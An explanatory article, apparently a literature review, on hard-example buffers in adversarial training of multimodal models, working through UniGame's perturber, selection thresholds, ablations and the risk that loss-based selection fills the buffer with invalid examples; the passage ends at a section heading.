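# Hard-example buffers in adversarial training of multimodal models: selection by score thresholds and the risk of training only on the hardest cases

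## Background: adversarial training, multimodal models and stored hard examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training, the standard defence, generates these examples during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. With a hard-example buffer, the training program also saves the examples the model currently handles worst and mixes them into later batches of ordinary data. Researchers have recently begun using such buffers with multimodal models, which work with more than one kind of data, usually images and text. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a model that attacks itself. It is still unclear whether concentrating on the worst cases makes a model more reliable or only more specialised, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, text models and contrastive training.

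### One attack on an image question

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of a Ferris wheel with the question "What ride is in the middle of the image?" After the team altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice, LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, replied "None". It answered "Carousel" and "Bus" when its image-reading component was replaced with those from two earlier defences, and "Ferris wheel" only with the component from the team's own defence.

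The perturbation budget limits the size of such an alteration. Here it was 2/255, so the attack could change each of a pixel's colour values, which are stored on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 2. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the general condition as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the alteration, ε is the budget and p determines how size is measured. The budget caps the largest single change when p = ∞ and the number of changed elements when p = 0. An attack on text swaps words or shifts the vectors that represent them inside the model, so a budget can apply to an internal representation as well as to the input.

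An attack looks for damaging alterations using the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. For classification and question answering, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The most common attack in this literature, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss and takes a small step in that direction. If the altered image is outside the budget, PGD brings it back inside, then repeats the process.

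### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of n examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its correct label, δᵢ for the alteration to the input, L for the loss and ε, again, for the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the alteration that gives the highest loss on each input. The outer minimum is training, which holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on them. In practice the two steps alternate batch by batch. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a model with a low training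 loss is safe against the attacks that PGD can find, but perhaps not against every attack within the budget.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, or clean examples. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on adversarial examples from a stated attack, and it depends on which attack is used. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3 percent on clean images, 56.1 percent against a one-step attack and 45.8 percent against a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. With ordinary training, their wide network scored 95.2 percent on clean images.

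Those figures are old, but multimodal models still show the same pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA answered 76.7 percent of questions correctly on clean images from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and 7.7 percent under attack at 2/255. After adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from an already trained model, it answered 66.7 percent correctly on clean images and 41.4 percent under attack. Robust accuracy on the training data can also be misleading, because in robust overfitting it keeps rising while robust accuracy on test data falls.

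### Two kinds of multimodal model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the input in a shared space. CLIP learns by contrastive training, which compares every image in a batch of N image-caption pairs with every caption. Training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768, so a single batch held more than a billion false pairs. Nearly all of these are easy to recognise as false, such as a photo of a dog with a caption about a bridge. The few difficult ones contain a hard negative, which is a wrong caption or image that lies very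 close to the right one in the shared space. A trained CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image with a caption for each class and choosing the closest.

Models that answer questions about images build on such encoders. In the typical design, described in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an encoder extracts features from the image, a connector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so an alteration that misleads CLIP can mislead LLaVA too. Defending CLIP can also help defend LLaVA. Wang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned only the CLIP encoder and put it back into LLaVA without changing the language model.

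A unified multimodal model answers questions about images and generates images. Its understanding branch is trained with a cross-entropy loss on the right answer given the image and the question. Its generation branch is trained with a loss that compares the produced image, or the codes that represent it, with a reference. The branches share a central network but often encode images differently. In *Janus-Pro* (2025), one encoder extracts semantic features for understanding, a separate tokenizer turns images into discrete codes for generation, and a single transformer processes both. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) attribute this split to the different needs of the two tasks, since answering questions relies more on high-level meaning and generating images requires fine visual detail. They also report that the branches do not yet improve each other much when combined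 in one model, and that gaps between the two abilities persist. The generation branch is useful for a hard-example buffer because it can produce attacks on the model's own understanding by turning altered internal representations into images.

### Online hard example mining

Selection by hardness is older than adversarial training. An object detector locates and names the objects in a photograph, and almost every region it examines is background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background examples per object in older detectors and around 70 in newer ones. Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers had handled this imbalance by bootstrapping, in which they trained a detector, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set, and trained again. That growing set of mistakes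 is a direct precursor of the hard-example buffer. Bootstrapping would make deep networks very slow to train, because they need hundreds of thousands of small updates and the model can't be updated during each search for false alarms.

Online hard example mining searches for hard examples within a single batch. Two images supply about 4,000 candidate regions. The network computes the loss on all of them, and the algorithm uses only the 128 with the highest loss to update the model. Overlapping regions show nearly the same thing and have nearly the same loss, so ranking by loss alone would select many near-copies, a problem that buffers share. The algorithm therefore takes the region with the highest loss, deletes the lower-loss regions that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next remaining region.

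This raised the mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried training on a much larger batch of regions, including easy ones, and reached 68.7. By that comparison, roughly half of the gain came from using more regions and the rest from leaving out the easy ones. The test measured ordinary detection in real photographs, so the result supports selecting hard examples but is not evidence about attacks.

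### Why store failures at all

Online mining throws its hard examples away after one update. Adversarial training has three reasons to keep them.

Adversarial training is slow because attacks take a lot of computation to make. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an attack of T steps needs T forward and backward passes through the network before the one pass that trains it, so each batch takes T + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues timed this for a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). Ordinary training took 55 minutes and adversarial training took 2,027, of which 1,813 went into making the attacks. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one reduced the time to 435 minutes, but robust accuracy fell from 47 percent to 22 percent. Zheng and colleagues also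 found that adversarial examples from one epoch, a full pass through the training data, mostly still fool the model in the next few. By starting each new attack from the saved alteration, they reached robust accuracy comparable to that of the ten-step attack in about two hours.

Informative failures are also rare. An input that the model already answers correctly and with confidence has a low loss and barely changes the parameters. Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained CLIP to keep attacked images away from wrong captions. Average robust accuracy over eleven classification datasets was 38.9 percent when the negative was the most similar wrong caption in the batch, but 0.2 percent when it was the least similar, because the model could satisfy the loss almost at once and had nothing left to learn. A loss over all the wrong captions in the batch reached 35.2 percent, and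 came within half a point of the hardest-only version on image captions and questions. Training in these experiments therefore needed hard cases, but could include easier ones too. Not every failure is worth keeping. Working with text classifiers, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning What to Fail On* that some errors expose a lasting shortcut in the model's reasoning while others are noisy or redundant.

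The third reason is that old failures can return when a model loses an earlier skill or defence through later training, which is called forgetting. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) shows that image classifiers that learn to withstand a new type of attack lose some of their robustness to the earlier type. Forgetting may even happen from one epoch to the next. In a toy problem in *MemLoss* (2025), with two classes of points in a plane, the boundary between the classes in epoch 116 fitted that epoch's adversarial examples but no longer fitted those of epoch 115. A toy problem proves little about large models, but Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks from the previous epoch still work. They reused those attacks to save time, while *MemLoss* treats their continued success as a defect and trains on the old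 examples again to correct it.

### The loop in five steps

Methods with a hard-example buffer differ in almost every detail, but most of them fit one cycle.

1. Generate: an attack alters clean examples, or a generator produces new inputs, with the aim of making the current model fail.
2. Score: the current model processes each candidate, which receives a hardness score, usually the model's loss on it.
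3. Filter: a cut-off removes the easier candidates. It can be a fixed score or a quantile threshold, which goes by rank; a cut-off at the 60th percentile keeps the hardest 40 percent of a batch whatever their losses are. A separate validity check asks whether the candidate still matches its question, caption or label. If an attack has erased the Ferris wheel from the picture, the loss on "Ferris wheel" will be high, and the model will be right to answer something else.
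4. Mix: training batches combine buffer entries with clean examples, either by drawing entries at random or by prioritised replay, which favours some entries over others. The clean share limits distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use.
5. Refresh: as the model changes, new entries replace old ones that it has learned to handle or that no longer resemble the attacks it faces.

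Kazoom and colleagues train a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In each round, a language model writes candidate sentences, and the program keeps only those that the classifier gets wrong and that three other models all label as intended. The program groups these examples by similar errors, and a learned rule selects among the groups. The classifier trains on the selected examples together with original data, and the next round collects a new pool of failures from the updated classifier. *DACE* (2026), a method for making language models safer against harmful requests, instead keeps an archive of past attacks from round to round, estimates how dangerous each one still is, and trains on a selection of them alongside new attacks.

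## A complete example: the hard-sample buffer in UniGame

A unified multimodal model may answer a question about an object correctly but fail to draw it, or draw it well but misdescribe it. UniGame, which Su and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, aims mainly to reduce this inconsistency. It post-trains a model that has already learned both tasks. The generation branch produces images that the understanding branch handles badly, and the understanding branch then trains on the ones it handles worst. Most of the experiments use Janus-Pro-7B.

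### Making the attack images

Training uses triples of an image x, a question q and the correct answer a. The image encoder turns x into visual tokens z, a sequence of vectors that the language model can process alongside words. A small added network, the perturber C, shifts these tokens by δ to give $\tilde z = z + \delta$, where ‖δ‖ is at most 0.02. The perturber has three layers and 2.1 million parameters. It computes a direction for each token, and one learned number sets the strength of the shift for all tokens. Unlike PGD, which starts a new search for every image, the perturber learns throughout training and needs only one pass to produce δ.

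The generation branch G then decodes the shifted tokens into an image, which the encoder processes like any other. Su and colleagues added this step because shifted tokens often correspond to no realistic picture, while the decoder restricts the attack to images that the model can generate. Decoding an image for every example takes a lot of computation. The budget of 0.02 applies to the tokens and does not limit the change in the pixels, so a small shift could decode into a visibly different picture, and the budget is not comparable with the 2/255 used in the attacks on LLaVA. The definition of the budget also does not specify which norm ‖δ‖ is.

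In the main text, the perturber sits after the language model, where image and question have already mixed, but the algorithm in the appendix applies it to tokens straight from the encoder. Anyone who reimplements UniGame has to choose between these two placements. Training updates only the perturber and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the language model. The image encoder stays frozen. Both branches use the language model, so training on questions can also affect the images the model generates.

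### What each part optimises

The perturber tries to raise the following quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta_C;\theta_U)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_U(\hat a\mid \mathrm{Enc}(G(C(\hat z;\theta_C))),\,q;\,\theta_U),\,a\big)\Big]-\lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. C alters the tokens, G decodes them, and Enc encodes the resulting image. The understanding branch, with parameters $\theta_U$, then gives a probability distribution $p_U$ over possible answers to q. CE is the cross-entropy loss of that distribution against the correct answer a, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}$ averages it over the clean examples that the attacks start from. The last term penalizes large alterations.

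The same cross-entropy, taken for one image at a time, is the hardness score H. The buffer $\mathcal{B}$ contains the decoded images whose score reaches a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{B}=\{\,G(\tilde z)\mid H(\tilde z)\ge\tau\,\},\qquad H(\tilde z)=\mathrm{CE}\big(p_U(\hat a\mid \mathrm{Enc}(G(\tilde z)),\,q;\,\theta_U),\,a\big)$$

The understanding branch lowers a sum of two losses, one on clean examples and one on examples from the buffer:

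$$\mathcal{L}_U(\theta_U)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_U(\hat a\mid z,q;\theta_U),a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_U(\hat a\mid z,q;\theta_U),a)\big]$$

The weight β sets how much the buffer counts, and for a buffer entry z must mean the tokens of the stored image. Su and colleagues combine the two sides in one min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta_U}\max_{\theta_C}\;\big(\mathcal{L}_U(\theta_U)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C(\theta_C;\theta_U)\big)$$

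Unlike the formula of Mądry and colleagues, this one uses a single network to produce all the alterations and includes the loss on clean examples in the objective. The symbol λ denotes both the weight of the whole attack term here and the weight of the size penalty inside $\mathcal{L}_C$.

The combined formula also differs from the algorithm in how new attack images affect the understanding branch. Under the formula, the branch should lower its loss on these images as well, because $\mathcal{L}_C$ depends on $\theta_U$. In the algorithm, it updates on $\mathcal{L}_U$ alone, so a new attack image can affect it only by entering the buffer. The text describes the buffer term as covering "current adversarial examples and mined hard cases", which fits neither version exactly.

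Su and colleagues support the design with a first-order argument. If the understanding loss L changes smoothly near z, the most damaging small shift points along its gradient, and so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\max}} L(z+\delta)\;\approx\;L(z)+\varepsilon_{\max}\,\|\nabla_z L(z)\|$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the budget. Training against the worst shift therefore also shrinks the gradient, which makes the answers less sensitive to small changes in the tokens. This is a reason for adversarial training in general. The derivation leaves out both the decoder and the buffer, so it gives no reason to prefer the hardest attack images to all of them.

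A second argument in the same appendix, about coverage, is a lemma that the images decoded from altered tokens include all those decoded from unaltered tokens, plus others. The inclusion follows immediately because the budget allows an alteration of zero. The lemma does not address whether the extra images resemble those the model will receive in use, but Su and colleagues still treat the average loss on the buffer as a stand-in for the loss on unfamiliar data.

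### The training loop

Each training step runs in this order:

1. The program samples a batch of clean triples and encodes the images.
2. The perturber alters the tokens, the generation branch decodes them, and the understanding branch answers the questions. The perturber then moves up the gradient of its objective, $\theta_C \leftarrow \theta_C + \eta_C \nabla \mathcal{L}_C$, where $\eta_C$ is its learning rate.
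3. On every m-th step, the program scores the decoded images and adds those that pass a hardness threshold and a CLIP threshold to the buffer.
4. The program draws hard examples from the buffer, combines them with clean ones, and moves the understanding branch down the gradient of its loss, $\theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta_U \nabla \mathcal{L}_U$.

The appendix gives neither m nor the number of hard examples in a mixed batch. The algorithm also has no step that removes old entries or rescores them. The buffer holds up to 50 images ranked by H, so a new image presumably replaces the lowest-ranked one once the buffer is full. If entries keep their original scores, an image that the model has since learned to handle could outrank a newer one that it still fails on.

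The perturber's learning rate is 5 × 10⁻³ and the adapters' is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 250 to 1, which worked best among ratios from about 25 to about 800. The perturber needs the higher rate because the understanding branch has far more capacity and would otherwise dominate. When the perturber dominates, the decoded images become less realistic and clean accuracy falls. Long runs of perturber updates led to oscillation because the attacks were succeeding nearly all the time before the understanding branch could adapt. Su and colleagues therefore alternate the two updates in short turns.

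An image must pass two cut-offs to be selected. The hardness threshold τ is the 60th percentile of H within each mining batch, and the image's CLIP similarity with its text must be at least 0.6. The settings also add a second term to H, defining it as cross-entropy plus a hinge term based on CLIP. A hinge term is zero on one side of a margin and grows on the other. Su and colleagues do not give its formula. If it grows as the image matches its text less closely, as a hinge penalty normally would, then badly matched images count as harder, and the separate CLIP cut-off has to remove them.

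### One mining step with invented numbers

The ten candidates below are invented. For simplicity the example omits the hinge term, so the hardness score is the cross-entropy alone.

| Candidate | Probability of correct answer | Hardness score H | CLIP similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.74 | too easy |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 | too easy |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.77 | too easy |
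| 4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.68 | too easy |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | too easy |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.69 | too easy |
| 7 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.71 | stored |
| 8 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.66 | stored |
| 9 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.63 | stored |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.41 | fails CLIP floor |

The 60th percentile falls between the sixth and seventh scores, at about 1.10. Candidates 7 to 10 exceed it, but candidate 10 falls below the CLIP floor, which leaves three images for the buffer.

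Candidate 10 has the highest loss, perhaps only because its image no longer fits the question, and it still counts toward the percentile. If the program applied the CLIP floor first and computed the percentile over the remaining nine, the threshold would drop to about 0.85 and candidate 6 would enter the buffer as well. Both tests appear in one line of the algorithm, and their order isn't specified.

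Suppose the model has not yet changed when the next mixed batch includes these three images, and the batch's clean examples have an average loss of 0.30. The stored images have an average loss of 2.17. With β = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, the understanding loss is 0.30 + 0.5 × 2.17, or about 1.38. Su and colleagues estimate that hard examples contribute roughly half of the gradient at this weight, though the actual share also depends on the size of the individual gradients.

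The supplement shows four real entries from the buffer. The model answered "Yes" to "Is the dog big?" when the correct answer was no, and it counted zero toilets where there was one. It also called a green train black and a black motorcycle grey. The two colour questions point to a weakness in the CLIP filter used as a validity check. Su and colleagues describe it as keeping images consistent with the text of the question, but "What is the color of the train?" fits a picture of a black train as well as a green one. If decoding had changed the colour to black, the image could pass the filter with "green" still attached as the answer, and training would penalize the model for correctly answering "black". The paper doesn't report how many stored images still match their original answer.

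### How much of the gain comes from the buffer

To separate the effects of the method's parts, Su and colleagues trained versions with some parts missing. Every version trained for 16,000 steps, and those that altered examples all used the same budget. Cosine similarity limited how far an altered example could move from the original, in either token space or the feature space of the decoded image.

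| Training | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 79.5 |
| Random noise added to tokens | 78.5 |
| Adversarial tokens, not decoded | 78.9 |
| Adversarial tokens, cosine limit | 79.6 |
| Adversarial tokens, cosine limit, buffer | 80.2 |
| Decoded images | 81.5 |
| Decoded images, cosine limit | 82.2 |
| Decoded images, CLIP filter | 82.7 |
| Decoded images, CLIP filter, buffer | 83.4 |

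The full method beats fine-tuning by 3.9 points. Decoding accounts for 2.0 of them, the CLIP filter for 1.2 and the buffer for 0.7. Without decoding, the buffer adds a similar 0.6 points. The buffer seems to help, but most of UniGame's advantage on this benchmark comes from the other two parts. VQAv2's test-dev split has 104,000 questions, so a 0.7-point difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. It could still be due to chance variation in training, because the table gives only one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs.

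Random noise made the model a point worse than fine-tuning did, so variety in the tokens alone does not explain the gains. In a preliminary experiment, however, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5 to 75.6 percent, while larger noise lowered it. The size of the adversarial budget also matters. A budget of 0.005 produced attacks too weak to expose many failures, and the gain on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about real photographs, shrank from 4.8 points to 1.7.

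The buffer that brings these gains holds at most 50 images. Su and colleagues justify this limit by saying that buffers of far more than 10,000 images would need a lot of memory and bring no noticeable benefit. This reasoning does not address sizes between 50 and 10,000. At the 384-pixel resolution of the experiments, 1,000 colour images take under two gigabytes even at four bytes per value, so memory is no obstacle to trying a buffer twenty times larger.

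An experiment on the CLIP threshold gives indirect evidence about the buffer. Su and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 0.35 under four different weights for the CLIP term. Accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.30 for every weight. The best combination reached 83.4 percent, the same as the full method, so these runs probably included the buffer. With the threshold at 0, accuracy was between 79.5 and 80.3 percent, lower than the 81.5 percent for decoded images with neither filter nor buffer. If the runs are comparable, selecting and replaying the hardest images without filtering out invalid ones is worse than not selecting at all. That would make sense, because an image that no longer matches its answer tends to have a high loss and so tends to enter the buffer. But the experiment was not designed to test this, and the inference depends on comparing two sets of results.

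Su and colleagues also plot the losses over 5,000 steps and find that the loss on buffer examples stays above the losses on clean and newly generated ones. They take this as a sign that UniGame keeps finding images that challenge the current model. This is weak evidence, because examples selected for high loss will usually have a high loss.

### Gains over fine-tuning and over the base model

UniGame's headline gains are relative to the original Janus-Pro. Fine-tuning on clean examples is the more informative baseline because it helps separate the effect of the attack images from that of further training.

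| Measure | Janus-Pro-7B | Fine-tuned | UniGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four understanding benchmarks | 71.4 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| Consistency score | 63.66 | 64.72 | 68.32 |
| GenEval (image generation, 0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| NaturalBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| AdVQA | 34.2 | 36.4 | 40.4 |

The choice of baseline makes the most difference on AdVQA, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to mislead a model. UniGame's reported gain there is 6.2 points, but fine-tuning alone adds 2.2, so the attack images and the rest of the method account for 4.0. On NaturalBench, fine-tuning alone adds only 0.1, so nearly all of the gain comes from the rest of UniGame. NaturalBench combines each of two images with each of two questions, and Su and colleagues report a score that awards a point only when the model gets all four combinations right.

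Neither benchmark measures robust accuracy, because both contain difficult inputs that people collected or wrote in advance rather than attacks on the trained model. The results tables include no test against PGD or a new perturber trained to attack the finished model. UniGame's results are therefore evidence about whether training on self-made attacks improves ordinary and difficult question answering, but it is still unknown whether this training makes Janus-Pro hard to attack.

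The consistency score is a weighted sum, 0.6 × UnifiedBench + 0.4 × (100 × WISE). In UnifiedBench, the model describes each of 100 pictures, draws a new picture from its description, and is scored on how similar the two pictures are. In WISE, the model draws images from 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge, and a multimodal model judges the images. UniGame beats fine-tuning by 0.06 on WISE, which accounts for two thirds of its 3.6-point lead in consistency. However, *TorchUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found no WISE gain over the base Janus-Pro.

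Scores also rose on other models, though these experiments were less controlled. The consistency score rose by 2.5 points for BLIP-3o and by 2.2 for Chameleon, two other unified models, after training on part of VQAv2. Su and colleagues also built two simple unified models. Accuracy rose from 60.4 to 66.4 percent in the one that used a language model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and from 28.9 to 53.2 percent in the one that used GPT-OSS. The second gain is hard to credit to adversarial training. GPT-OSS handles only text, so the team had to add a new trainable layer to connect it to the image encoder, and much of the improvement may come from training that layer. The comparison doesn't include a version with fine-tuning alone.

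UniGame can also follow another post-training method, RecA, which trains a model to reconstruct images from its own understanding of them. After RecA, 5,000 steps of UniGame raised the model's score by 0.5 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and by 1.27 points on UnifiedBench. Its GenEval score stayed at 0.86. The additional training took about ten GPU-hours.

### Unclear thresholds and missing experiments

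The symbol τ stands for the hardness threshold in the definition of the buffer but for the CLIP threshold in the algorithm. A reader who follows only the algorithm could conclude that UniGame filters samples by similarity and uses hardness only to rank them.

The CLIP threshold is more puzzling. The settings give a minimum of 0.6, but the best result in the threshold experiment came at 0.30, and the highest value tested was 0.35. Raw CLIP similarities seldom get far above 0.35 even when the caption fits the picture, so a raw minimum of 0.6 would reject almost every candidate and leave the buffer nearly empty. Perhaps the 0.6 refers to a rescaled similarity, though the paper mentions no rescaling. Doubling would turn 0.30 into 0.60, and mapping the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1 would turn 0.20 into 0.60.

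The public documentation does not resolve the matter. Su and colleagues direct readers to TorchUMM, a shared codebase for unified models, and Luo and colleagues count UniGame among its five post-training methods. But in April 2026, the *Post-Training Methods* page of TorchUMM's documentation listed configuration files for only the other four. Until someone confirms the scale in the code that produced the results, 0.30 on raw similarities is the safer starting point for a replication, because accuracies have been measured at that threshold.

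There are no such measurements for the two settings that most directly control how far training concentrates on hard cases. Su and colleagues call training "numerically stable" for β between 0.3 and 1.0, meaning that it does not break down, but they give no accuracies for different values. The main text cites a figure for the effects of τ, β and the budget, but the figure's caption names only the budget. No result shows what happens at the 40th or the 90th percentile. In the published sweeps of the learning-rate ratio and the CLIP threshold, accuracy on VQAv2 peaks at 83.4 percent, which is also the headline result. The team seems to have chosen these settings on the same benchmark it then reported, which would make the headline result somewhat optimistic.

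Su and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly Janus-Pro-7B and used few datasets. For hard-example buffers, two missing controls matter more. Every reported version with a buffer also trains on clean examples, so no experiment shows what the model would lose if it trained on the buffer alone. No version fills the buffer with randomly chosen attack images that pass the CLIP filter, so the 0.7 points could come from either replay or selection by hardness. Shrivastava and colleagues included a similar control in their test of online mining, when they trained on easy regions as well as hard ones.

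## Choosing what enters the buffer: hardness scores, thresholds and validity checks

UniGame scores an image by the model's loss on it, compares that score with the others in the batch, and checks the image against its text. Other methods make each of these choices differently. The score and the cut-off together determine how many broken examples the validity check has to catch.

### Loss, outright failure and average reward

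The loss is the hardness score that takes the least compute. It needs one forward pass, and it separates a narrow miss from a confident error. But it measures only the probability of the correct answer, so it can rank a question the model answers correctly as harder than one it gets wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "green" for two images. On the first, the model gives "green" a probability of 0.40 and no other colour more than 0.30, so it answers correctly with a loss of 0.92. On the second, it gives "green" 0.45 and "black" 0.50, so it answers wrongly with a loss of only 0.80.

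Attack success measures only the outcome. Kazoom and colleagues keep only the text candidates that the classifier gets wrong. Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, do the same with ordinary data for a small model that answers questions about images on a phone. The model answers every item in the training pool, rules check the structured answers, and a larger model grades the open-ended ones. Pass or fail is close to what a user would care about, but all failures get the same score, so ranking them requires another measure.

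Neither score suits a task with no single right output, such as describing or generating an image. For these tasks, a method can have the model make several attempts, give each a reward, and use the mean reward as the score. This takes more computation, since eight attempts mean generating eight descriptions or images instead of running one forward pass. The mean is also noisy. If rewards vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of eight has a standard error of 0.07, and choosing the candidates with the lowest means favours those on which the model was merely unlucky.

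### Fixed, quantile and top-k cut-offs

The ten invented losses in the UniGame example ran from 0.05 to 4.61. Suppose training later cuts each loss to a quarter of its value. The table compares a fixed threshold, a quantile threshold and a top-k rule, which keeps a set number of the hardest candidates.

| Cut-off | Admitted at first | Admitted later | Probability of correct answer for the easiest example admitted later |
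|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss of 1.10 | 4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 60th percentile | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Top 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |

With the fixed threshold, fewer examples enter the buffer as the model improves, until almost no new ones do. That is reasonable if the attacks have stopped working, but the right threshold is hard to guess in advance and differs between kinds of question. The quantile avoids this guess by admitting the same share of every batch, however easy the batch has become. As a result, the buffer here stores an example that the model already answers correctly with a probability of 0.71.

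Top-k selection keeps the k hardest candidates, so how extreme they are depends on the size of the pool. The top 2 of 10 candidates are the hardest fifth, while the top 2 of 1,000 are the hardest 0.2 percent. UniGame's ranked buffer probably applies a top-k rule in addition to the percentile threshold. When Su and colleagues reduced the buffer from 50 images to 30 and then 10, VQAv2 accuracy fell from 83.4 percent to 83.1 and 82.5. The last figure is slightly below the 82.7 percent they reached with no buffer. They attribute the drop to a lack of diversity, which is plausible, but the examples in a smaller ranked buffer are also harder on average, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

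Ranking can also fail on ordinary multimodal data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compares ways of choosing 5 percent of a large set of image instructions. Training on a random 5 percent kept 89.3 percent of the full set's performance. Training on the examples ranked highest by Deita, a scoring method for instruction data, kept 85.8 percent, and ranking by CLIP similarity kept 85.4 percent. Neither score measures how hard an example is for the current model, so the result is a warning about ranking in general.

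### How invalid examples accumulate

Invalid examples tend to have a high loss, so a hardness test favours them.

Let u be the share of candidates that are invalid, a the chance that an invalid one passes the hardness test, and b the chance that a valid one does. The invalid share of the buffer is then

$$\frac{u\,a}{u\,a+(1-u)\,b}$$

If 5 percent of 10,000 candidates are invalid, and 90 percent of the invalid candidates but only 20 percent of the valid ones pass the hardness threshold, then 450 invalid and 1,900 valid candidates enter the buffer, and 19 percent of it is invalid. If the model then improves until only 5 percent of valid candidates pass, 450 invalid candidates still enter but only 475 valid ones do, and the invalid share rises to 49 percent. This happens because the model has learned most of what the valid candidates could teach it, even though the attack produces valid images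 at the same rate as before.

A validity check that removes four in five invalid candidates leaves 90 of them and lowers their share to 16 percent, assuming it never rejects a valid candidate. If it also rejects half of the valid hard ones, which is plausible for unusual pictures, the share is 27 percent.

A fixed threshold produces the fall in b. A quantile threshold limits the damage: if it admits 40 percent of candidates and 5 percent are invalid, at most one entry in eight can be invalid, even when every invalid candidate passes. The drawback is that easy examples make up the rest. However, a top-k rule that keeps the hardest 200 of the 10,000 candidates could fill the whole buffer from the 500 invalid ones.

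These numbers are invented, but experiments with wrong labels show the same effect. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on the highest-loss tenth of each large batch. With correct labels on CIFAR-10, this reached 90 percent accuracy, against 87 percent for random selection. When 10 percent of the labels were switched at random, random selection still reached 85 percent, but high-loss selection fell to 28 percent, and the examples it selected contained far more wrong labels than a random sample would have. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, high-loss selection reached only 42 percent with correct labels, against 54 percent for random selection. With switched labels, it ended at 4 percent against 50. A model trained on a mix of buffered and clean examples should lose less accuracy than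 one trained only on the selected tenth.

The choice of what a validity check compares matters as much as its strictness. UniGame's CLIP filter compares the image with its text, so it can miss a change in a train's colour. Hashmi and colleagues check the answer. They keep a failure only if its original answer is reliable. When a larger teacher model writes new training items from that failure, it must answer each item again from the image without seeing the stored answer. They discard the item unless the teacher gives the same answer over repeated attempts.

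They then compared specialists trained on these failure-based mixtures with specialists trained on the same amount of random data. The best failure-based specialist raised the average document-reading score from 70.9 to 72.5, while the best random-data specialist lowered it to 70.3. On perception, reasoning and following instructions, the two differed by at most 0.7 points. The failure-based mixtures also contained explanations and new questions from the teacher, so the gain on documents cannot be attributed to selection alone.

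### MATE: hard cases for both branches

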